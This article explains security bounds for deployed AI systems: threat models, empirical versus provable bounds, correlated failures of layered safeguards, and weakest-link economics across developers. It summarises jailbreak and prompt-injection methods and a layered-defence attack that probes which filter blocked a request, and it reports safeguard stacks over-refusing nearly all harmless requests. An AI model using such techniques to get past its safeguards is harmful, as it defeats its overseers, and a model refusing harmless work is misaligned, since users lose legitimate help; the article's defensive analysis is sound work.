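# Empirical and provable security bounds for deployed AI systems, and the weakest-guard problem

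## What a security bound is

A security bound is a limit on how often attackers can defeat a system's protections. In a system that contains an AI model, this usually means getting the model to give help its developer meant to withhold, such as instructions for making a weapon, or to take an action its developer meant to prevent, such as sending a user's private files to a stranger. People who build, buy or regulate these systems want to know how likely that is before a real attack. They can attack the system themselves and reason from the results, which yields an empirical bound. Or they can try to prove that no attack of a certain kind succeeds more often than a stated rate, which yields a provable bound. Both are harder because of the weakest-guard problem, which is that a modern system has several protections and may be only as secure as the one that is easiest to get past.

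### The parts of a deployed system

The core of a deployed AI system is a large language model, a neural network that reads and produces text. Developers train it to predict the next word across an enormous body of writing, then fine-tune it, or train it further, to follow instructions and to refuse some of them. *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* (Williams-King, Le and colleagues, 2025) explains that developers may train refusals with examples of requests that break the rules, paired with the responses the model should give. This refusal training gives the model a tendency to refuse, but it doesn't produce a list of forbidden inputs that anyone could check for gaps, and the model can act on many more inputs than fine-tuning can cover.

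The developer then builds other safeguards around the model. An input filter, often a smaller model, checks each request and blocks those that look dangerous. An output filter checks the answer before the user sees it. Monitoring looks for suspicious patterns, sometimes across many conversations, so that staff can investigate or close an account. Access rules determine who may use the model and for what. Many systems also give the model tools, such as a web browser or an email account. Permissions limit how it can use them, and sometimes a person must approve an action first. Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI*, a summary of the International AI Safety Report, describes developers layering safeguards so that one can compensate for flaws in another, a strategy called defence in depth.

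A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. Some take very little skill. Williams-King and colleagues recount that from September 2022 to July 2024, a single short sentence could override the developer's standing instructions on OpenAI's leading models. When a model can use tools, an attacker can also target it without talking to it, by leaving hostile instructions in a web page or email that the model will read. This is called prompt injection.

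Red-teaming means looking for such failures on purpose, as an attacker would. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) used one model to attack another, logged every attempt and had a panel of independent judges decide which answers were really harmful. The paper distinguishes attackers who send one prepared prompt, and who increasingly fail, from adaptive attackers, who study each refusal and adjust. A security bound has to cover adaptive attackers.

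### Threat models and vulnerability

Any statement of how secure a system is depends on a threat model, which specifies who the attacker is, what access and budget they have, and what counts as their success. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI in robots and other machines, says that attack success rates are meaningful only under a defined threat model, and that rates measured under different threat models are not directly comparable.

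A security claim depends heavily on the attacker's access. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) ranks attackers from "white-box", who can see the whole model and its defences, to "no-box", who have no direct access to either and no knowledge of them. It also counts computing effort and any constraints on the attack as parts of the attacker's capability. A chatbot might hold up well against an anonymous customer with an ordinary account and a weekend to spare, but not at all against someone with a stolen copy of the model and unlimited time to retrain it, so security against each attacker is a separate claim.

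With the threat model fixed, the quantity of interest has an exact definition. Let $T$ be the set of all attacks that the threat model allows, and let $p(a)$ be the share of harmful goals on which attack $a$ succeeds. The system's vulnerability is

$$V(T) = \sup_{a \in T} p(a),$$

the highest success rate that any permitted attack could reach. (The supremum, "sup", is in effect the maximum.) Two consequences follow directly. Widening the threat model can raise $V$ but never lower it. And a combination of methods counts as an attack too, if the budget allows it: if one method works on goals 1 and 2 out of a hundred and another works on goals 2 and 3, an attacker who tries both reaches 3%, although neither method alone does better than 2%.

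Vulnerability in this sense does not depend on what anyone has discovered. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and, in the companies' words, "have always existed". For any threat model broad enough to include the new attacks, the systems were as vulnerable before the discovery as after it, though estimates of their vulnerability had been wrong.

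### Bounds from attacks and bounds from proofs

A successful attack sets a lower bound on $V$. If a red team has an attack in $T$ that succeeds on 3% of goals, then $V$ is at least 3%, and no later finding can lower that bound for the system as tested. In *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) make the same point about image classifiers, where the attacker alters a picture slightly so that the network mislabels it. They note that any attack gives a valid lower bound on the true risk.

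A proof gives an upper bound on $V$. If someone proves that $p(a) \le 0.2$ for every attack $a$ in $T$, including attacks nobody has thought of yet, then $V$ is at most 20%. *Security Matters* (2018), a survey of the field, says that a successful attack gives a system's minimum risk and a proof gives its maximum. It adds that the maximum is more interesting for applications but much harder to get, because an attacker only has to show one way in, while a defender has to show that none exists.

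Many papers measure how often a model stays correct under attack, so their "lower bound on robustness" is an upper bound on vulnerability. A "security floor" means the same thing, because a minimum level of security sets a maximum success rate for the attacker.

Take a toy case. A company draws up 100 harmful goals for its chatbot. Its red team finds working attacks on 3 of them. Separately, a mathematician proves that no attack in the same threat model can succeed on more than 20. So

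$$3\% \le V \le 20\%,$$

and that is all anyone knows. It is tempting to read 3% as the realistic figure and 20% as the pessimistic one, but nothing in the evidence supports this. The true value could be 3%, with a proof technique too crude to show it, or 20%, with a red team that missed most of what was there. The midpoint has no special standing either.

Further work can narrow the range. A better attack that succeeds on 8 goals raises the lower end to 8%, and a sharper proof might reduce the upper end to 12%. If an attack succeeds on 25 goals, the proof contains a mistake, one of its assumptions is false, or the attack is outside the threat model. Both numbers must also apply to the same attackers. If the proof covered only prompts of under 200 words but the red team could use prompts of any length, the 3% and the 20% would bound different quantities, and even a test result of 30% would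 not contradict the proof.

For some small networks, researchers have almost closed the gap between guaranteed and measured accuracy. *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods* (2020) examined image classifiers trained to be provably robust, and compared the accuracy that a proof could guarantee with the accuracy left after a standard attack. Correcting known faults in the attack changed the measured accuracy by 0.58 to 1.61 percentage points and, in the best case, brought it within 0.46 points of the guarantee, so at least part of the original gap had come from weak attacks.

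### What a failed attack shows

If the red team tries a hundred methods on some further goal and every one fails, the result gives only a trivial lower bound of zero on the success rate. It gives no upper bound, because an upper bound has to cover the methods that the team did not try. *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness* (2024) notes that a classifier that resists attack $A$ may still fall to a stronger or unseen attack $A'$. Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, extends the point to computer security as a whole. Watching a system fail shows that it is insecure, but no observation establishes that an arbitrary system is secure.

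Inferring an upper limit from failed attacks requires an assumption, such as that future attackers will resemble the testers, or that this kind of search would have found a weakness if one existed. Uesato and colleagues recommend asking explicitly whether the evaluation would detect inputs that break the model, if there were any. An empirical bound is only as good as the answer to that question. Statistics can attach a number to the inference, but only after the assumption is made.

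Such assumptions have a poor record. Uesato and colleagues used the term "obscurity" for the difference between a model's true risk and the risk that a particular attack reveals, and they looked for it in published defences. One defence had kept a classifier 75% accurate under the attack in its original evaluation, but accuracy fell below 10% under their stronger attack. Another fell from 75% to zero. A third method, which trains the network on attacked images, had originally scored only 47% but lost almost nothing, so its score was the only informative one of the three. A year later, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues wrote in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) that others quickly show most papers proposing defences to be incorrect, and they blamed much of this on the difficulty of security evaluation. The distinction between surviving tests and having a low vulnerability also matters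 for decisions, including the one in the June 2026 dispute over what evidence should be enough to release Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5.

### What "provable" means

A proof avoids this problem by covering every attack in $T$ at once, but it depends on premises, and in security some of these always concern the attacker. Herley distinguishes assumptions about what attackers cannot do ("this computation would take too long") from assumptions about what they can do ("they have the file of scrambled passwords"). If attackers can do something the proof assumed they couldn't, a successful attack will expose the mistake. But no observation will ever show that they lack an ability the proof assumed they had, so the defender will keep paying for unneeded protection.

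A security proof can cover only some kinds of attack, as a case from cryptography shows. In the late 1990s, the US standards agency NIST was choosing a new encryption standard, and one candidate cipher, DFC, came with a claim of "provable" security. NIST's *Status Report on the First Round* explained that the proofs covered some forms of attack under a particular mathematical model. Other researchers had applied attacks from outside that model to reduced versions of the cipher. DFC's designers conceded that "provable security is not a panacea outside its domain of applicability", but maintained that it added something.

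Modern cryptographers usually prove security by reduction. They pick a problem that nobody knows how to solve quickly and show that anyone who could break the scheme could also solve the problem. For a signature scheme, for example, the proof shows how to turn a program that forges signatures in a certain time into one that solves the hard problem in not much more time. If no program can solve the problem that fast, then no program can forge signatures in the time assumed.

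RSA, a 1977 cryptosystem still in wide use, depends on a number $N$ that is the product of two secret primes. The security proofs for RSA schemes show that anyone who can break them can also solve the "RSA problem", which is to undo the public scrambling operation without the private key. Anyone who can factor $N$ can do this, so the schemes are secure only if factoring is hard, which nobody has proved. Schneier (2026), in *Will AI Break Cryptography This Week?*, repeats a 2018 remark that proving the theories behind this kind of one-way operation is among the great open problems in computer science.

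How hard $N$ is to factor also depends on its size, and the evidence for this is empirical. According to Scientific American, RSA Security, the company that RSA's inventors founded, published a list of challenge numbers in 1991. On September 3, 2026, Eric Lu announced the factors of an 862-bit (binary digit) number from the list. According to Cook, in *New RSA number factored*, a key of that size is about as strong as a conventional secret key of 74 bits, which an attacker would need up to $2^{74}$ guesses to find. Sixteen days later, Weis (2026), in *RSA-896*, published the factors of an 896-bit number, found with Anthropic's model Claude. The work took ten days and about 30 GPU-years of computing. Eisele (2026), in *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?*, reports that Weis used Claude to adapt existing factoring software.

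Every reduction for RSA is still valid. The theorems prove that a scheme is secure if factoring and related problems are hard at a given key size, and that condition is now false at 862 and 896 bits. Ivezic (2026) writes in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* that 2048-bit RSA is still out of reach of non-quantum computers. That is the minimum size in use today, according to McPherrin (2026) in *I've factored the RSA keys of a Certificate Authority…*, and the web abandoned 1024-bit keys more than a decade ago. Engineers had left a wide margin because they expected factoring to improve.

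The general assumption can also weaken while the keys in use remain secure. In November 2026 Anthropic reported a quantum attack on certain structured lattices, the mathematical objects behind some newer encryption standards. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a review group of cryptographers, found that security would grow much more slowly than people had believed if designers scaled the standards up in a certain way. But at the smallest sizes now in the standards, the attack would need far more than $2^{1000}$ quantum operations, so it is not a practical threat.

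A provable bound therefore still has an empirical part, which is its assumption. Confining the empirical part to one clearly stated assumption can be a large improvement, because many people can then attack the same problem for a long time. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, argues that confidence in cryptography should come from its ability to withstand rigorous scrutiny and to evolve, not from an absence of attacks. People have studied factoring for centuries, whereas an assumption about how a new language model responds to strange prompts has been studied for perhaps a few months.

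### Security and reliability

These bounds all concern security, which depends on the worst input that an attacker can find and send. They don't measure reliability, which is the average failure rate over the inputs that ordinary users send. Uesato and colleagues write reliability as an expected value and security as a supremum, and warn that a model can do very well on average and arbitrarily badly on the worst input.

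A chatbot that gives a dangerous answer to one prompt in a million would fail about once a day if it received a million ordinary prompts a day. That failure rate could be acceptable for many products. But an attacker who finds one of the bad prompts can send it repeatedly and succeed every time. Halving the number of bad prompts halves the ordinary failures, but only makes the attacker search longer.

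The average failure rate and the worst case also need different tests. A random sample of ordinary use gives an unbiased estimate of the average, and a larger sample makes that estimate more precise. A sample of attacks tends to understate the worst case, and testers cannot tell from their results by how much.

Ordinary software shows the same split. Williams-King and colleagues cite estimates of 15 to 50 bugs per thousand lines in an average professional program, against 0.01 in a NASA application of 400,000 lines. The NASA application would therefore have about 4 bugs, compared with 6,000 to 20,000 in an average program of the same length. This is excellent reliability, and NASA spends about $30 million a year on it. Ordinary use would trigger one of the 4 bugs only by chance, but an attacker could search for them and might need only one.

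## How the weakest safeguard limits a layered system

Whether the weakest safeguard sets the limit for a whole system depends on how many of the safeguards an attacker has to get past. Suppose a company offers its model through a chat window with a good filter and through an email assistant with a poor one. An attacker who wants the model's help with something harmful needs only one of them to work. If the best attack on the chat window succeeds on 5% of harmful goals and the best attack on the assistant succeeds on 30%, the attacker will use the assistant, and improving the chat filter changes nothing. Writing $V_r$ for the vulnerability of route $r$,

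$$V \ge \max_r V_r.$$

The two sides are equal if the attacker must stick to one route. An attacker who can try both routes on every goal may do better, up to 35% in this example if the safeguards on the two routes fail on entirely different goals. The weakest-guard claim is therefore true for separate routes, and may understate the problem. A stolen copy of the model is another route, as is a rival company's less protected model if the attacker only cares about the result.

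The claim is false when a single request has to get past every safeguard. A question typed into the chat window might have to pass an input filter, then the model's own refusal training, then an output filter, and any of them can stop it. Whatever the attack, the share of goals on which all three fail can't be larger than the share on which any one of them fails. If $V_i$ is the vulnerability that the route would have with safeguard $i$ alone, then

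$$V_r \le \min_i V_i.$$

When an attack must get past every safeguard on a route, the route is at least as strong as its strictest safeguard. Adding a weak one does no harm, provided it doesn't interfere with the others. Real systems usually have several routes with several safeguards on each, and such a system is no stronger than its easiest route.

How much redundancy helps depends on the attack. Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, discuss the internet's 13 root name servers, which are meant to keep the service running as long as one of them survives. If an attacker has to guess a separate password for each server, taking over all 13 takes about 13 times the effort of taking over one. If all the servers share a flaw that opens a back door, taking over the whole set is hardly more work than taking over one. And if an attacker can corrupt a single server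 and use it to quietly subvert the rest, extra servers only add places to break in. Similarly, if an AI company puts five filters around a model but lets one administrator account switch them all off, anyone who steals that account's password can disable all five.

### The arithmetic of correlated failures

For layers on a single route, the size of the benefit depends on whether they fail on the same inputs. Suppose a strict filter lets through a share $p_1$ of attack prompts and a loose filter lets through a share $p_2$. If their failures are independent, a share $p_1p_2$ gets past both. In general the share is

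$$P(\text{both fail}) = p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)},$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the two failures. It is zero if they are unrelated and positive if a prompt that fools one filter is more likely than average to fool the other. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, point out that this is an exact identity for two safeguards that face the same input. It follows from the definition of correlation: the covariance of the two failures is $P(\text{both fail}) - p_1p_2$, and dividing it by the two standard deviations, whose product is the square root above, gives $\rho$.

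If a strict filter misses a share $p_1 = 0.05$ of attack prompts and a loose one misses $p_2 = 0.10$, and their failures are independent, then $p_1 p_2 = 0.005$ of the prompts, or 5 in 1,000, get past both. If the failures have a correlation of $\rho = 0.5$, the square root in the formula comes to about 0.065, and the share rises to $0.005 + 0.5 \times 0.065$, or about 38 in 1,000. The share cannot exceed 0.05, because a prompt that gets past both filters must get past the strict one. It reaches that ceiling at a correlation of about 0.69, when every prompt that gets past the strict filter also gets past the loose one. A correlation of 0.5 therefore removes most of the benefit that adding the loose filter would bring if failures were independent.

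Patil (2026), in *CivicShield*, shows how much can depend on $\rho$. CivicShield is a proposed seven-layer design for government chatbots. Patil considers an attacker who escalates gradually over a long conversation, and assumes that the attack gets past a filter that judges meaning 30% of the time, a tracker of the conversation's state 15% of the time, an anomaly detector 20% of the time and human reviewers 5% of the time. Multiplying gives

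$$0.30 \times 0.15 \times 0.20 \times 0.05 = 0.00045,$$

or 0.045%. The four rates are estimates that Patil drew from the literature, and Patil writes that the results "require empirical validation". Patil also warns that three of the four layers rely on understanding what the text means, so an attack that disguises its meaning well might fool all three, and gives combined rates of 0.8%, 3.5% and 8.2% for rising levels of correlation.

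The last of these is impossible under Patil's own assumptions, since the attack still has to get past reviewers who miss only 5%. As correlation rises, the formula behind it approaches the miss rate of the leakiest layer, when it should approach that of the strictest. But the correct ceiling of 5% is still more than a hundred times the headline figure, and the four assumed rates aren't enough to determine how far below 5% the true value lies. Patil also ran a prototype of four automated layers on public collections of harmful requests. It caught 71.2% of one and 47.0% of another. It caught every gradually escalating conversation too, although those did not come from an outside benchmark.

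Even with a correct value for $\rho$, the result is an average over one batch of prompts. It does not bound vulnerability, because an attacker needs to find only one prompt that passes both filters. Adding the second filter still helps, since someone guessing blindly would need about 200 tries at a joint rate of 0.5%, compared with 20 against the strict filter alone.

### Why separately built safeguards fail together

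Software engineers faced the same question long before language models. In N-version programming, which *Reliability via N-version programming?* (The Shape of Code, 2026) dates to 1978, several teams write the same program from the same specification. The computer runs all the versions and takes the majority answer. The hope is that teams working separately will make different mistakes. Cost kept the method rare, but according to The Shape of Code, people are experimenting with it again now that language models can write programs cheaply.

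Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explained why separate teams are not enough. For each input $x$, let $\theta(x)$ be the share of all the programs that such teams might write that would fail on $x$. Later writers call this the difficulty of the input. Now pick two programs at random, with no connection between them. On a given input, both fail with probability $\theta(x)^2$. Averaged over all the inputs that users send, the chance that both fail is $E[\theta^2]$, and by the definition of variance

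$$E[\theta^2] = (E[\theta])^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\theta).$$

The term $(E[\theta])^2$ is the average probability that two programs both fail if their failures are independent. The variance is never negative, so on average two programs fail together at least this often, and exactly this often only if every input is equally difficult. The extra joint failures can occur even if nobody copies anyone else's mistakes.

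Eckhardt and Lee illustrate the point with two coins. Under one condition each coin lands tails with probability 0.4, and under another with probability 0.6. Someone picks one condition at random and tosses both coins under it. Each coin lands tails half the time, so if the tosses were independent, both would land tails with probability 0.25. The actual probability is $0.5 \times 0.4^2 + 0.5 \times 0.6^2 = 0.26$, because the coins share a condition.

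The gap is small there because 0.4 and 0.6 are close together. It grows when failures are rare and concentrated on a few inputs. Eckhardt and Lee considered a hypothetical population of programs that fail on average twice in 10,000 runs, where none of the programs fail on about 99% of inputs. A majority vote among five versions reduced the failure probability by about two orders of magnitude, but would have reduced it by more than five if failures were independent. Getting below one failure in a billion took 17 versions, instead of the 5 needed under independence. They had to invent the distribution because almost nobody had collected data on what it looks like in practice.

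Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from a single specification and were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each program read simulated radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor missile. After passing 200 acceptance tests, every program ran on the same million random inputs.

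Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst gave the right answer on 99% of the tests. But two or more programs failed on the same test 1,255 times. If they had failed independently, each at its own rate, this would have happened about 126 times. On two of the tests, eight programs failed.

Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is the same as comparing the angles, which is true in exact arithmetic but not at a computer's limited precision. More than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. This second fault caused one program to fail 231 tests and another to fail 37, and all 37 were among the 231. The pair's joint failure rate therefore equaled the smaller of the two individual rates, which is the highest the formula above allows.

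A common education does not seem to explain the result, because all the shared faults that Knight and Leveson had analysed appeared at both universities, and the most experienced real-time programmer's program contained several of them. Knight and Leveson suggest that parts of the problem were hard for everyone. They also suggest that ordinary testing had already removed the mistakes peculiar to one program and left the common ones. Something similar could happen to safeguards that developers tune against the same public collections of attacks. The experiment covered one small problem, in programs of 327 to 1,004 lines, and Knight and Leveson say they don't know whether the result extends to others.

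The difficulty model also applies to filters, with attack prompts in place of inputs. If 90% of attacks are familiar and 10% are strange, and each of two filters misses 1% of the familiar ones and half of the strange ones, then each filter misses 5.9% of attacks overall. Multiplying the two overall rates predicts that 0.35% of attacks get past both filters. The actual figure is 2.5%, about seven times as high, even though the filters are independent on each prompt.

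An attacker can make this much worse by sending only strange prompts, 25% of which get past both filters. Eckhardt and Lee assumed that inputs arrive at random from a fixed distribution, which is reasonable for radar echoes. Alotaibi and Ahmed note that the analogy with reliable software no longer holds here, because an attacker who can see what the safeguards have in common can choose the distribution.

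### Safeguards that fail on different attacks

Difficulty need not be the same for every safeguard. Littlewood and Strigini apply the model to two different systems for detecting intruders on a computer network. If system $A$ misses attack $x$ with probability $\theta_A(x)$ and system $B$ misses it with probability $\theta_B(x)$, and their average miss rates are $Q_A$ and $Q_B$, then

$$P(\text{both miss}) = Q_AQ_B + \mathrm{Cov}(\theta_A, \theta_B).$$

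A covariance, unlike a variance, can be negative. If the attacks that are hard for $A$ are easy for $B$, the pair does better than independence predicts. Littlewood, in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, had already shown that this is possible in theory when engineers deliberately make the components different. The two detectors with the best individual scores may therefore not be the best pair.

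Littlewood and Strigini distinguish three ways to pursue such differences. Designers can isolate the teams or machines from each other ("separation"), which achieves independence at best. They can require different methods, such as different algorithms for the same task, without knowing exactly what effect this will have ("forced diversity"). Or, if they know each component's weaknesses, they can choose components that cover for each other ("tailored diversity"). In defence in depth, tailoring means making each layer strongest against the attacks most likely to get through the others.

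Tailoring also helps against an attacker who chooses what to send. Suppose one filter misses 1% of attacks in English and 20% in other languages, and a second filter has the opposite pattern. If half the attacks are in English, each filter misses 10.5% overall, and multiplying these averages gives an estimated combined miss rate of 1.1%. But if the filters' failures are independent within each language group, only 0.2% of attacks get past both ($0.01 \times 0.20$). Switching languages doesn't help the attacker, because this rate is the same in both groups. Even if failures within a group are as correlated as possible, at most 1% of attacks get through.

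That calculation needs miss rates for each type of attack, but Littlewood and Strigini complained that published tests of intrusion detectors often gave only averages. The calculation also covers only the types someone has thought to list. If an attacker finds a new type on which both filters are weak, the problem with the strange prompts recurs.

### Measuring correlation between AI safeguards

Companies often justify layering by saying that different safeguards will make different mistakes. According to Alotaibi and Ahmed, nobody had measured whether this was true for any pair of safeguards around a language model. The safeguards could share a weakness, because they all surround the same model and many filters have much less computing power than the model they protect.

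Alotaibi and Ahmed added seven safeguards to Vicuna-7B, a small open model, and repeated the experiment on Llama-2-7b-chat, which refuses more readily. Two safeguards looked for statistically unusual text. Two were probes, simple classifiers that read the model's internal activity. One was a separate model with 8 billion parameters that classified prompts and answers as safe or unsafe. The other two were a standing instruction that encouraged refusal and a procedure that ran several slightly altered copies of the prompt and took a majority vote. They then tested each safeguard with automated attacks that adapted to it, using 100 harmful requests in three independent runs.

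The paper separates three quantities that are easy to confuse:

| Quantity | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Shared vulnerable requests | Can an attacker get the same harmful requests past each safeguard, using a new prompt for each? |
| Shared failure on a prompt | Do two safeguards fail on the same prompt? |
| Success against the assembled system | How often does an attacker beat all the layers together? |

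None of these determines the others. For example, two safeguards might both fail on the same request, but each on a prompt that the other would have caught. The correlation formula describes safeguards failing together on the same prompt, while a company running the system needs to know how often attacks get past all the safeguards.

Alotaibi and Ahmed found no pair of safeguards that failed together more than the attack's results without safeguards would explain. On shared requests, correlations between safeguards ranged from 0.49 to 0.65, excluding pairs that involved the 8-billion-parameter classifier. These correlations do not by themselves show that the safeguards have the same blind spots, because repeated runs of the attack on Vicuna with no safeguards also correlated with each other, at 0.620 on average. Only five of the 21 pairs of safeguards exceeded this baseline, by at most 0.026,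 while the baseline itself varied by 0.094 between pairs of runs.

Much of the correlation came from the requests. Vicuna complied with some kinds of harmful requests more readily than others, regardless of the safeguards around it. When Alotaibi and Ahmed controlled for how often the unprotected model complied with each request, the average correlation fell by 71%. This is the difficulty effect that Eckhardt and Lee described, with harmful requests as the inputs. The safeguards are still not independent, so swapping one mechanism for another may do little about the requests on which they all fail.

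The main finding on shared prompts was that most of the safeguards did almost nothing. Of 800 attack prompts, two safeguards blocked none, one blocked 7 and another 30, while the classifier blocked 786. The two that blocked none had a correlation of 1 with each other because neither ever changed the outcome. A designer who saw only the correlation might conclude that the two shared a blind spot and replace one of them, when the actual problem was that neither blocked any attacks.

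The assembled system was weaker than expected from separate tests of its safeguards. With all seven in place, attacks succeeded on 2.3% of requests. The rate with the classifier alone was 3.0%, too close to show whether the other six helped, so Alotaibi and Ahmed removed the classifier and attacked those six together. In separate tests, 47.3% of requests had got past every one of the six, so that was the predicted success rate. The measured rate was 57.3%, compared with 64.7% for the best of the six alone. None of the four pairs they also tested did better than its stronger member. On Llama-2, the six together let through 6.3% of requests, compared with a predicted 1.3%.

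The paper attributes the gap to interactions between layers. The layers run in sequence, and some change the prompt or the model's behaviour before the next layer runs. The inequality for layered routes assumed no such interference. An estimate built from separate tests is therefore a best case, and here it was wrong by ten percentage points.

The classifier's good result depended on the attack. Alotaibi and Ahmed tried a second method, in which another language model read the target's replies and revised its own prompts. It tested a median of 24 candidate prompts per request, compared with 720 for the original search. Every other safeguard let through less than before, but the classifier let through 19%, up from 3%. Its vulnerability is therefore at least 19% in any threat model that includes both attacks. Since $p_1$, $p_2$ and $\rho$ all change with the attack, a correlation measured under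 one attack cannot be used in a calculation about another.

Some of the finer comparisons are less certain, because an automated judge decided whether each attack had succeeded. It changed its verdict on 4.7% of repeated judgments. One author read 618 responses, most of them difficult cases, and counted more successes than the automated judging had. Even with the author's verdicts in place of the automated ones, no pair of safeguards was clearly above the baseline.

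Both target models date from 2023 and have about 7 billion parameters, so the percentages are weak evidence about the systems companies deploy now. Under the main attack, Vicuna without safeguards gave harmful help on 74% of requests, and Llama-2 on about 15%. Even between these two models, the share of the correlation that difficulty explained fell from 71% to 34%, and the baseline on Llama-2 ranged from 0.17 to 0.50, too unstable to use. Alotaibi and Ahmed say that their study does not establish the same pattern in frontier models, in companies' private systems, in long conversations or for prompt injection.

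The distinction between the three quantities holds for a model of any size. The experiment is also a counterexample to the general rule that separate tests give a safe upper limit for the whole system. Finding out whether the gap in a current system is ten points or a tenth of a point would require attacking that system.

It may be harder to measure how much the layers' failures coincide ($\rho$) in good systems than in bad ones, because good systems rarely fail. Alotaibi and Ahmed chose a weak model for this reason. A company whose layers stop all but a handful of test attacks has too little data to estimate $\rho$, yet the claim that several layers together are far stronger than any one of them depends on $\rho$ being small.

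### What a blocked request reveals

Layers multiply an attacker's work only if the attacker has to defeat them all at once. A combination lock with three dials of ten digits has 1,000 combinations. If the lock clicks whenever a dial reaches its correct digit, a thief can solve the dials one at a time, in at most ten tries each, or 30 in total. A fourth dial would multiply the work by ten if the lock were silent, but would add at most ten tries if it clicks.

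If an AI system shows which layer blocked a request, an attacker can adjust the prompt until it passes that layer, then start on the next. McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025), in *Layered AI Defenses Have Holes*, found that layers which had stopped conventional attacks did far worse against an attack designed for layered systems. They advise developers to give every refusal the same format and response time, so that users can't tell which component blocked the request.

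Uniform refusals are compatible with Kerckhoffs's principle, the rule in cryptography that a system should stay secure even if attackers know how it works. A thief may know that the lock has three dials without knowing which are currently right. Uniform refusals do have a drawback, because honest users whose harmless requests are refused won't learn what went wrong. The lock comparison also overstates the security of layered safeguards, because the dials are independent and the layers may not be. If one change to a prompt tends to get it past several layers together, the attacker has far fewer than 1,000 combinations to try, even when the system reveals nothing.

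### The case for defence in depth

Correlation reduces the value of a second layer without making it worthless. Adding safeguard 2 to safeguard 1 lowers the attacker's success rate by

$$p_1\bigl(1 - P(\text{2 fails} \mid \text{1 fails})\bigr),$$

which Alotaibi and Ahmed point out is positive whenever the new safeguard blocks anything that the existing one lets through. In the earlier example with $\rho = 0.5$, the loose filter is worse than the strict one and often fails on the same prompts. It still stops about a quarter of what the strict filter misses, cutting the rate from 5% to 3.8%. It becomes useless only at the ceiling, where it catches nothing new.

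Even a modest reduction can matter if the company limits the number of attempts. If it closes any account after 50 tries, and each try is independent of the others, an attacker facing only the strict filter has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once. Adding the loose filter reduces this to 85% if the two filters' failures have a correlation of 0.5, and to 22% if their failures are independent. Layering helps in both cases, but the company gains much more from a layer that fails on different prompts.

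Experience with conventional software supports the same conclusion. Knight and Leveson wrote that N-version programming may be less reliable than the independent model predicts, but that their result did not show that it never works. They suggested that more versions might make up the difference. Littlewood and Strigini report that multi-version systems in experiments were much more reliable on average than single versions. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) describes the use of diverse software in Airbus aircraft and railway signalling, where no catastrophic failure caused by a software design fault had been reported up to then.

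It is unclear how much of that record is due to the diversity. Littlewood and colleagues found too little public data to say whether putting the same effort into other methods would have worked as well. Boeing decided against diverse software for its 777 because keeping the versions separate would have restricted communication between software and system engineers, which itself protects against mistakes.

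The most obvious drawback of AI safeguards is that they refuse harmless requests. In tests by Alotaibi and Ahmed, Vicuna on its own refused 8% of a set of harmless requests. When the seven safeguards were tested separately, 60% of the requests were refused by at least one of them. The assembled system refused 83%, including 23 requests out of 100 that no single safeguard had refused. On a larger set of harmless requests, it refused 398 out of 400. McKenzie and colleagues, who designed an attack on layered systems, still call defence in depth a sound principle, but a layer has to block enough attacks to justify the legitimate requests it refuses. The six layers without the classifier refused 82% of harmless requests and let through 57% of attacks. The classifier alone refused 26% of harmless requests and let through 3% or 19% of attacks, depending on the type of attack.

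## How the least protected model limits the protection of all

A company can strengthen every route into its own system, but it can't fix a rival's weaker safeguards. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), a post by the research nonprofit FAR.AI, argues that the security of the ecosystem therefore depends heavily on the weakest safeguards among the frontier models an attacker can reach.

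### Weakest-link goods

Economists have a name for this arrangement. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From Weakest-Link to Best-Shot*, imagined a low-lying island where each landowner builds the stretch of sea wall along their own property. The sea comes in over the lowest stretch, so everyone is only as safe as that stretch allows. A weakest-link good is one whose total equals the smallest contribution:

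$$X = \min_i x_i,$$

where $x_i$ is the protection that contributor $i$ provides. Varian (2004), in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, applied the idea to computer systems and found that the contributor with the lowest ratio of benefit to cost determines how reliable the system is.

A small example shows why this leads to underinvestment. Suppose developer $i$ gets a benefit of $v_i \ln X$ from overall protection $X$ and pays 1 for each unit of its own. It wants to stop at $X = v_i$, where one more unit costs as much as it brings in. A careful developer with $v = 10$ wants 10 units, and a careless one with $v = 2$ wants 2. The careless developer stops at 2, and so does the careful one, because a third unit would cost it money without adding to overall protection. The best level for the two together is 6. If the public also has a stake, with $v = 24$, the best level for everyone is 18.

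Two developers with $v = 10$ would do much better. Both want 10 units, and 10 is also best for the pair. Hirshleifer thought free riding was a milder problem for weakest-link goods than for goods where contributions add up, because nobody can count on a neighbour to make up for their own shortfall. But that result holds only when contributors are similar and trust each other. If each expects the other to stop at 1, both stop at 1. No agreement between developers makes them count the harm to people who are neither their customers nor their shareholders.

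### FAR.AI's leaderboard

In June and July 2026, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (*AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026) ran the same attacks on four hosted models: SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

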